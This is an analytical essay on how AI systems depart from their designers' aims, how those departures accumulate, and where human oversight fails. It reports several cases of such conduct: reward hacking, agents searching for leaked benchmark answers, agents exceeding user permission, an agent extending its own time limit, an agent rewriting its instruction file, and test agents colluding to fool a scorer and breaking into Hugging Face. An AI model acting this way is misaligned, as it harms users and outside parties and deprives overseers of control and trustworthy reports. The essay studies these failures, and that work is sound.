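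Neural networks have millions or billions of weights, so they can fit the same data in many different ways. D'Amour and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy on the usual test, but their accuracy varied much more on pictures that were pixelated or had altered contrast. The researchers found a similar problem in models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Models that performed alike on photographs from familiar cameras performed differently on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data.

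In CoinRun, designers could have worked out from the levels that an agent might learn to run to the right. But with underspecification, even someone who knew the data and the training method perfectly couldn't predict which rule a particular copy would learn. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the rule either, since all the copies pass it. A hospital that had checked one model and then replaced it with a retrained copy of equal accuracy would need to check again. D'Amour and colleagues recommend additional tests based on the conditions in which a model will be used, which helps if the testers can think of the right conditions.

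### What recent language models do

Most of these experiments concern small systems trained for one job. Language models know a great deal about what people want, which might help them avoid such mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, June 2026) tested four of them on the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of tiny worlds that DeepMind researchers designed in 2017. The model moves around a grid and receives a visible reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designers care about. Çağatan and Zhao ran each model for 100 episodes of up to 50 steps and told it only what the grid looked like, which symbol stood for the model and which moves it could make.

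Some of their average scores were:

| World | Model | Visible reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a hazard. The visible reward penalises the shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always does. All four models preferred the shortcut, which produced the gap between the two scores. They took it whether or not the supervisor was present, so they were not misbehaving only when unsupervised.

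Boat Race is a simplified version of the lagoon problem. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares, collecting a small reward each time, even after it had written in its reasoning that it was doing so. This looks more like poor play than a successful exploit, although Çağatan and Zhao present it as reward hacking. The loop did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden one, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned more of each by completing proper laps.

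Good scores could also be misleading. In Safe Interruptibility, the hidden reward measures whether a model lets itself be shut down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did extremely well because it mistook the shutdown square's symbol for an item to collect. It walked into the square and, once the episode ended, concluded that it must have picked the item up.

Unclear instructions seem to explain at least part of the models' behaviour. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its aim in Boat Race was to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They concluded that unclear instructions were not the main problem, since this was still far below the 48.4 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking had reached without that instruction. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models.

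When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models (1.5 to 14 billion weights) on the visible reward, that reward reliably rose, but the hidden reward did not improve and sometimes fell. The models' existing knowledge let them find a fairly rewarding strategy at once, and they settled on it before trying the safer one. Using larger models or prompting them to explore more did not solve this.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) tested AI models on realistic programming instead, using 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux operating system. People had already fixed these problems in later public versions of the code, which careless test-builders sometimes leave where the AI can find them. Gui removed all traces of the later versions, cut off the internet and let the models read files but not change them, so that they had to work out the answers. Eight models from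 five Chinese developers attempted each task three times, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline.

Nearly all of the eight models went looking for the answer anyway. They usually made an honest attempt first and searched when they got stuck, starting with the project's recorded history and, in some cases, moving on to the rest of the computer. In one run, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere on the machine. GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that a fix existed and tried to download it. When that failed, it worked out a solution by studying the code, so at least in that case it could do the job properly.

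The models searched more on harder tasks. None searched on two of the easier ones, correcting a badly written email address and adding a missing label for a file type. Claude Opus 4.8 made no attempt that Gui counted as cheating on any task.

Gui's categories are rather broad. Looking through the software installed on a computer can be ordinary engineering, and Gui accepts that it probably was in one task about a program that would not build. Some of the other searches may have been equally innocent. Gui also argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answers, but the study did not test how they were trained. The claim does fit the comparison by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, in which models exploited flaws more often after reinforcement learning. Gui could not include OpenAI's models for technical reasons. (The barriers around Gui's models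 held, unlike those around the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.)

Cheating also makes it difficult to measure how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

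### From one shortcut to wider misbehaviour

Researchers at Anthropic found that the effects of reward hacking can spread beyond the task at hand, so designers cannot always treat each case separately. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models, choosing tasks they knew were open to cheating.

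The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests of quite different misbehaviour that had not been rewarded. When the researchers asked it about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to hide its real aims. When they asked it to help write a program to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

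The researchers' explanation is that cheating is associated with other kinds of bad conduct in the text a language model first learns from, so training that strengthens one also strengthens the others. They tested this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The model was rewarded for the same actions as before but learned something different from them, because the instruction changed what those actions meant.

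The set-up was artificial because the researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose the vulnerable tasks. The result shows what can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. Still, it combines two problems that are easy to treat as separate. The flawed tests caused reward hacking, and what the model learned from it then generalised to situations where the scoring was correct.

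### Are these just fixable mistakes?

A sceptic could accept all of these cases and still call them ordinary engineering errors. On this view, someone wrote a bad scoring rule or left a gap in a test, and people corrected the mistake once they noticed it.

A good deal of evidence supports this view. Removing the extra coils fixed the tokamak controller, and moving the coin greatly improved the CoinRun agent. When a robot claw fooled its human judges by hovering between the camera and an object, researchers added visual cues to make depth easier to see. Gui thinks that Anthropic has resolved earlier reports of Claude models looking up answers in this way, and the clean record of Claude Opus 4.8 supports that. *AI Finds A Way* also includes its cases because they were surprising, so it can't show how common such failures are among all trained systems.

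But after designers correct one unintended behaviour, a system may learn another. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. At first the play area had no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers put walls around the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The seekers later learned to ride on top of boxes because of a quirk in how the simulation applied forces, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the new walls. The researchers could fix each of these problems but couldn't have listed them in advance.

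The reply also works better for some failures than for others. It fits reward hacking well, because the score or the test usually has a particular flaw that designers can repair. In CoinRun, the reward had no flaw. To prevent that kind of failure, designers have to guess which coincidences in the training data will matter later, and a less artificial setting may have thousands of them. Underspecification leaves even less to correct, because all the copies of the model have passed the same test and nothing has gone wrong yet.

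The sceptic's reply doesn't refute the second premise, because a departure that can be fixed is still a departure. It does count against the larger argument if people can find and repair such flaws before they do much harm. In most of these cases, people found the flaw by noticing a strange result and then examining what the system had done. That is easy enough with a video game, but the tokamak physicists learned of their controller's flaw only after the controller had strained the machine.

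## How small departures become long-term outcomes

An AI agent may take thousands of actions before anyone looks at its work, and many copies of it may be running at once. The third premise is that departures from the designers' intention add up under these conditions. Errors can compound within a task. A system can also change the people or data it later learns from, or seek resources to achieve a modest aim. Many systems acting together may have effects that none would have alone. The evidence for these mechanisms is very uneven. Compounding follows partly from arithmetic, while the claims about whole societies rest mostly on argument.

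### Errors over many steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing without one is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a reviewer catches and repairs nine in ten mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. Over 1,000 steps, however, the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, which is roughly the same as for 100 steps without the reviewer. Cutting errors to a tenth therefore allows a task only ten times as long at the same risk.

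Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has used this arithmetic to argue that language models must go wrong in long answers, since every word carries some risk of error. Yet within a few years, the tasks that models can complete have grown from minutes to hours long. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if mistakes are permanent, and an agent writing software can run the program, read the error message and try again.

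Repair changes the result a great deal. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in a share p of its steps, and every later step has a chance q of finding and fixing any mistake still outstanding. The number outstanding rises until repairs balance new mistakes, at an average of:

outstanding mistakes = p/q

If p is 0.01 and q is 0.1, the average is 0.1, and it is no higher after 10,000 steps than after 100. Without repair, an agent would have about 100 uncorrected mistakes after 10,000 steps.

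Current agents don't seem to correct enough of their errors to avoid compounding altogether. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, found that METR's measurements roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person. If this pattern held, a model that completes half of ten-hour tasks would reach a 99 per cent success rate only on tasks shorter than nine minutes. The fit describes only the tasks METR chose.

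Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models the long but simple task of keeping a running total, along with everything needed to do it. Accuracy per step still fell as the run went on. When the researchers planted wrong answers in a model's record of its earlier work, it made more errors of its own. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided this effect, so the weakness may be temporary.

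Learned heuristics are harder to repair than slips. If an agent mistypes a number at step 40, it may notice at step 41. If training has taught it to make tests pass by any available route, it applies that heuristic at both steps, and a second copy of the model acting as reviewer may share the heuristic. In the formula, q is then close to zero, and it is exactly zero for actions that nobody can undo.

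Losing one instruction early in a task can have the same effect. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, relay a report about an agent that was working through a user's email inbox and had been told to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the history and dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. This is a second-hand account of a single case, but the deletions clearly all followed from the missing instruction and were not independent errors.

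### Agents that exceed their permission

Two studies from 2026 measured unauthorised actions by AI agents, which are easy to overlook because the agent may still do its assigned job well. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 documented cases of such actions and turned them into 286 test tasks. Each task had an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions outside the user's permission, none of which the agent needed to take to finish. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also posts sensitive code there from the user's account.

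The researchers ran four recent models at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for 6,864 runs in all. Agents exceeded their permission in 19.2 per cent of runs. Across combinations of model, effort level and software, the rate ranged from 10.5 per cent, for one using GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6 per cent, for one using GLM 5.3. Agents that completed the task exceeded their permission about as often, in 19.1 per cent of runs.

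Agents exceeded their permission in 19.3 per cent of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort, so more reasoning made almost no difference. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to exceed their permission more often than hostile instructions planted by an attacker did, at 23.5 against 17.6 per cent. Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their permission in 14.0 per cent of runs, against 21.6 per cent for the rest. This difference doesn't prove that asking helps, because agents may ask more often in tasks where they would have stayed within their permission anyway.

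The 19.2 per cent rate probably doesn't apply to everyday work, since the tasks used to measure it come from cases where agents had already gone wrong. If it did apply, and each task were independent, a user who delegated ten tasks would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one overstep.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, set a harder test. Each of their 648 tasks offered a sufficient but laborious way to do the job, along with an attractive shortcut outside the agent's permission. An agent asked to draft a follow-up email, for example, could use the contact record it had been given or search a manager's mailbox for more background. No one told the agent to overstep, but the results of its permitted actions contained details that made the next, forbidden action look natural. The study covered 13 models and 25,207 runs, and some of the results were:

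| Model | Completed the task | Exceeded permission | Completed it within permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93% | 61% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92% | 43% | 53% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 24% | 63% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 27% | 3% | 25% |

The models that completed the most tasks also overstepped the most, at rates of 43 to 61 per cent. This is partly because a model that does little has few chances to overstep, as with the Llama model. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the largest Qwen model overstepped less than the smaller ones.

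Cao and colleagues present their study as a stress test, so these are not everyday rates either. They accepted a task only if overstepping occurred in at least two of eight trial runs. For 86 per cent of the analysed tasks, at least one model finished without overstepping, so it was usually avoidable. But human reviewers who checked 20 tasks judged the permitted route workable in only 70 per cent of them, which suggests that some tasks were unfair.

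The oversteps were also consistent. Each model attempted each task four times. On tasks where they overstepped at least once, the three models with the highest rates did so in about 83 to 86 per cent of attempts. Rerunning such a model, or taking a majority vote among copies of it, would therefore not remove the problem as it might remove random errors.

Within a run, agents tended to collect too much data early on, and later to widen the task or continue past its end. But neither study shows that a small overstep causes a larger one. Zhang and colleagues gave their agents five minutes per task and say that long delegated tasks have not yet been tested. The results are better evidence that small departures keep happening than that they grow.

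### Systems that change what they learn from

A system that learns from people's behaviour may also influence that behaviour, and so change its own future training data. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, named this process and asked when a system would exploit it. A news service might train a program to predict what its readers will click on. The program could raise its accuracy score by learning their tastes, as the service intends, or by making those tastes more predictable, which the service does not want.

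A program trained only on the present click can still learn to influence later ones. Researchers tested this with a small game in which one action gave more reward immediately and the other improved the next round. They rewarded each system only for the current round, so it should always have chosen the immediate reward. In some runs, they added an outer training process that compared several learners over time and copied the most successful. Learners that improved their own future rounds scored well in that comparison, and some of the resulting systems gave up immediate reward to improve later rounds. In a simulated recommendation service, systems trained with a strong outer process likewise became more accurate by changing the users.

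The researchers had some success with a simple remedy, moving the learners between environments so that a learner no longer benefited from the changes it had made. A company could in principle do the same with groups of users, although the simulation was far simpler than any real service.

Evidence from real services is less alarming than the theory. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of content, but their political polarisation did not measurably change. The experiment can't rule out slower effects, or society-wide effects, since almost everyone else still had the algorithmic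 feed, but it is evidence against the idea that a recommender quickly reshapes its users' opinions.

AI agents can change their own later behaviour more directly by editing their instructions. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to the file that governed its behaviour. Its user noticed the change only two weeks later. They argue more generally that a safety test applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. If the system keeps changing, its expected harm may later rise above an acceptable limit, even if the original test contained no errors.

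### Instrumental goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that a sufficiently advanced system could become dangerous even with a harmless aim. His example is a robot built to play chess. If someone switches it off, it will play no more chess, so it has a reason to resist. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire some, perhaps by breaking into other machines. Survival and power are instrumental goals, which a system seeks because they help with many other goals, so no one has to give it a desire for them.

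Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They define the power of a situation as how well a perfect planner could do from there, averaged over many possible rewards:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a possible reward function, V*(s) is the most total reward the planner could expect starting in situation s, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because power concerns what the planner can still achieve.

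Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to permanent shutdown, and the right door leads to a room from which the agent can reach any one of three other permanent states. If the four final states have different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards to the states. In 18 of them, the best state lies behind the right door, so a perfect planner goes right in three-quarters of the assignments. With 99 final states behind the right door, it would go right in 99% of them. Turner and colleagues extended this result to any environment with a certain kind of symmetry, in which one choice leaves open options equivalent to all of the other's, plus more.

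The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent knows how the world works and plans perfectly, and, in the shutdown case, that it values the distant future almost as much as the present. The claim about "most reward functions" also counts every assignment of rewards as equally likely, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose and could make shutdown the best state. Above all, training does not produce perfect planners, and it may produce systems that do not maximise anything. Turner himself has since warned against using the theorem to predict what trained systems will do. His later paper with Prasad Tadepalli relaxes the need for perfect planning, but still requires a system that people could redirect towards many different outcomes.

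The theorem therefore shows why resources and continued operation are useful for many aims, but not that a given system will recognise this or act on it. Michael Cohen and co-authors nevertheless rely on this kind of reasoning when they propose barring developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Researchers have to observe AI agents to find evidence that they seek resources for an ordinary task.

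### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in a test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It came out in August, on the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

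The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving secret data called a flag. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep every agent isolated from the internet and from the other agents.

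Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, there were 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents that ran out of legitimate ideas with time left would start to explore their surroundings. Many found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Within a few days, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

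The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, which would have been enough for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had not implemented such a check, but hundreds of agents spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive it.

That search led to the break-in. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the solutions online. METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better, since many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. About 700 agents took part. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined. In their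 written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but they treated helping the other agents as useful.

The agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private collections of code. The main events, as the two reports and Hugging Face's disclosure date them, were:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving notes for one another in the shared store |
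| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team observes the message board and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 4–7 July | Agents' heavy use brings down the store; OpenAI finds they had taken control of it, makes repairs and restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then locks them out |
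| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 19 July | A separate alert draws OpenAI's attention to agents inside its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face made the attack public. It had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

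A habit from training led to the incident. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents had earned reward for working around broken tasks. One agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time from there. This kind of probing became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the research model. Cheating on a timestamp harmed no one, but the same habit led to a break-in at another company when agents had an impossible task, days to work and hundreds of collaborators.

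METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the explanation comes from OpenAI. METR's own findings are also limited, because there was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. These agents sometimes made errors or described the attackers' conduct too favourably.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier because it required impossible tasks, very persistent models and a way for them to communicate. In later experiments, agents were more than a hundred times less likely to compromise such systems when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers. This result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, but it suggests that the usual safeguards matter.

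The case is mixed evidence for Omohundro's argument. The agents acquired passwords, computing power and helpers because these were useful for passing a test, and at least a fifth of those METR studied showed interest in altering the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. However, they showed little sign of a drive for self-preservation. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks and would help only other agents.

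Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the incident a major warning shot in a Planned Obsolescence post giving her personal view. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating and hiding information became useful ways to do that. Since this describes instrumental goals almost exactly, it is less of a rival explanation than it sounds.

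### Many systems at once

A departure too small to notice in one decision can have a substantial effect when a system is widely used. Suppose a bank's software scores 10,000 loan applicants, with a typical random error of 10 points per score and a bias that lowers every score by 1 point. The random errors largely cancel, shifting the average by only about 10/√10,000, or 0.1 points. The bias still lowers the average by 1 point, however many applicants there are. An officer who checked a single application could hardly detect the bias among the random errors.

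*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes how small departures might become long-term outcomes. Machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure, so a society that relies on it improves its measurements but not necessarily the things they are meant to track. Police could reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and companies could increase people's wealth on paper while those people lost control of real resources. The figures would look good each year, and by the time people understood that something was wrong, they might depend too heavily on the systems to change course.

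Christiano also described a more abrupt possibility. If training sometimes produces systems that seek influence, those that best hide this are the most likely to pass testing and spread. They might behave well for years, until a war or natural disaster disrupted the institutions that kept them in check and many of the systems failed at the same time.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that people have always hired others who know more than they do, such as lawyers and doctors. Economists have studied these relationships at length. The usual problem is that the hired party works less hard or charges more than it should, and Hanson saw no evidence that this problem becomes catastrophic as the hired party becomes cleverer. His reply is a reasonable challenge to the abrupt scenario but is less convincing against the gradual one, because clients rely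 on courts, rival professionals and visible results to keep lawyers honest, and AI systems might come to run or produce all of these.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), argues more broadly that people could lose influence even if no AI system seeks power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and followers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, these institutions lose a reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement may be sensible for whoever makes it, and a firm or country that refuses may lose to its competitors. The effects also reinforce one another, since people who lose economic power have less political influence to protect what remains.

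States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Some need little tax from their citizens and have been less responsive to them. Others, such as Norway, have remained democratic, so a state's reduced dependence on its citizens doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, later one of the investigators in the Hugging Face case, doubted the argument when it appeared. He argued that if each AI system reliably did what its user wanted, people could have AI representatives to protect their interests, warn them about the trend and help them coordinate against it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people who acted on such warnings individually would lose out to competitors. But good advice and easy negotiation are what people would need to act together, and the paper gives no strong reason to think they would fail.

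No experiment has tested either scenario at the scale of a society, and people have resisted harmful trends before by voting, suing and striking. The third premise requires only that departures add up across many uses, as the skew in the loan scores does.

### Consistent aims or incoherent errors

Long-run failures could come from a system that steadily pursues the wrong thing, as in Omohundro's argument, or from one that wanders. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave language models the same problems repeatedly and divided the error into a part that recurs every time, called bias, and a part that changes from one attempt to the next, called variance:

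error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance/(bias² + variance)

Across multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were generally more coherent on easy problems, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent and sometimes less so. The researchers concluded that failures of future AI might look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

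A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), objects that larger models were more coherent in most of the settings tested, and that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is far from the ordinary one. The second objection is more serious. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 30 and a variance of 10, and its successor has 2 and 6. Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 25 to 75 per cent, although both bias and variance fall. The measure is also based on a model's answers, not its aims, so an agent that tried a different trick on every attempt to deceive the same scorer could look highly incoherent even though its purpose never changed.

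Evidence from agents is mixed. The repeated oversteps that Cao and colleagues recorded are mostly bias in this sense, since the same model tended to cross the same boundary each time it came up. At Hugging Face, the agents pursued one aim for days and divided the work among themselves. Yet the aim rested on a false belief about the scorer, and they could have earned the same marks on the first evening. They also duplicated effort, fell into conflicts and sometimes crashed their own machines.

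## What human oversight requires, and where people fall short

OpenAI's staff had the means to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but they did not realise in time what the agents were doing. The fourth premise is that human overseers have this problem in general and cannot reliably catch departures from the designers' intention in time. Whether that is true depends on what a person needs to oversee a system and how often people at work have it.

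### Positions and moments of oversight

A human in the loop must approve or take part in each decision. A human on the loop watches the system run and can step in, but the system doesn't wait for permission. A human in command decides whether to use the system at all, for which purposes and within what limits. In a bank that automates its lending, an employee who signs every refusal is in the loop. A supervisor who watches the day's refusals and can suspend the software is on the loop, and the director who let it decide small loans but not mortgages is in command. In everyday usage, people often say "human in the loop" for all three.

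*The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, divides oversight into three stages: steering before the agent starts, real-time monitoring while it runs, and post-hoc auditing after it finishes. Part of the primer's evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents do ordinary research tasks.

One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The proper method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the permitted range, and the team at first thought the agent had succeeded. When they checked its steps, they found that it had measured only one fly and used it to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to average. Anyone who checked only the output would have accepted the work, though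 the same procedure could easily give a wrong answer with another fly.

Auditing caught this error, but only after the run. For quicker checks, the lead researcher looked for a few visible signs that an analysis still made sense. A walking fly's left and right front legs alternate, so if they don't alternate on a plot, an earlier step has gone wrong. He could not rely on the plot to catch an error that shifted every label by one video frame, because the graph would still look plausible. Such an error is easy to make because Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one.

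Steering reduces the need to notice errors. A user can restrict which files an agent may open, cap its computing time or break a job into small parts. This works only if the user foresees the problem and the limit holds. When the company Sakana AI tested its research agent, The AI Scientist, some experiments exceeded their time limit. The agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

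### Four conditions for effective oversight

The European Union was about to legally require effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but nobody had clearly defined "effective". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions under which a human overseer reduces risk. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan because it has wrongly matched the applicant to a debtor of the same name, and an employee reviews the refusal.

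| Condition | What the employee needs | How she might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to reverse the refusal that really takes effect | The software restores its own decision overnight |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to suspect the mistake and correct it | Her screen shows only a credit score |
| Self-control | The ability to make up her own mind and act on it | This is her three-hundredth file of the day and she can't concentrate |
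| Fitting intentions | The wish to correct mistakes | Her bonus depends on closing files quickly |

If any one of these requirements is missing, the wrong refusal will probably stand. Wiener's patient with locomotor ataxia has causal power without epistemic access, because the patient's muscles work but send back no signal.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible for what happens. An organisation that puts someone in charge who lacks these may get a person to blame but no protection. Passi and Singh borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this position. *Don't blame me* (2026) studied people overseeing drones and found that those with no meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with a crash than those with a meaningful choice. This fits the theory, although the finding concerns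 how people felt.

The definition leaves open how much knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues require enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight, but an organisation may find out only after a failure that its staff had too little. Employers can at least influence the other conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats them partly as a matter of giving people a decent job, with a stimulating task and some autonomy, since bored employees are less likely to stay attentive. Adding a confirmation button is easier than giving users a usable account of what an agent has done, and Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed had concentrated on ways to intervene and neglected what users need to know first.

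### Requisite variety

An older argument from cybernetics puts a lower limit on what any overseer needs. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, argued in 1956 that a controller can keep a system in the desired state only if it has enough different responses to match the different things that can go wrong. He called this the law of requisite variety. In the simplest case, where any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance:

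number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

If an agent can go wrong in 12 ways and the overseer has 3 responses, she cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 4. If only one outcome is acceptable, she needs 12 responses, one for each fault.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, use a heating system to illustrate variety. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a powerful one whose thermostat measures the temperature only once a year. They also distinguish what a controller can do from what it will do, and count only what it will do. For example, an employee who may approve or refuse every request but always approves has only one response.

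People may still be able to oversee complex machines. They need separate responses only for faults that call for different ones, and a stop button works for many faults because it halts the agent whatever it was doing wrong. However, it also halts useful work and can't undo what has already happened, and the overseer still has to know when to press it. People can also reduce the number of things that can go wrong. For example, if an agent has no permission to delete files, nobody has to be ready for it to delete the wrong ones. Chin and colleagues add that people can keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling every AI system involved.

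### Limits of attention and skill

Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a careful person needs 30 seconds to review each one. An hour of the agent's work then takes five hours to review, so five people could keep up only if they worked without breaks. One person could spend six seconds on each action, or review 120 properly and skip the other 480. If she picked the 120 at random, she would have a one-in-five chance of seeing any particular harmful action. If only 5 per cent of the actions needed a person's attention, she could review them in 15 minutes, but something else would have to identify those actions first.

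Records of real agents can be just as long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which researchers asked five cooperating agents which two of the American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, probably longer than looking up the answer.

People who review each action separately can also miss the actions' combined effect. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), an essay for Tech Policy Press, describes a hypothetical record of 47 approvals that gives no indication of where they lead. A user might sensibly approve every step without ever agreeing to the result.

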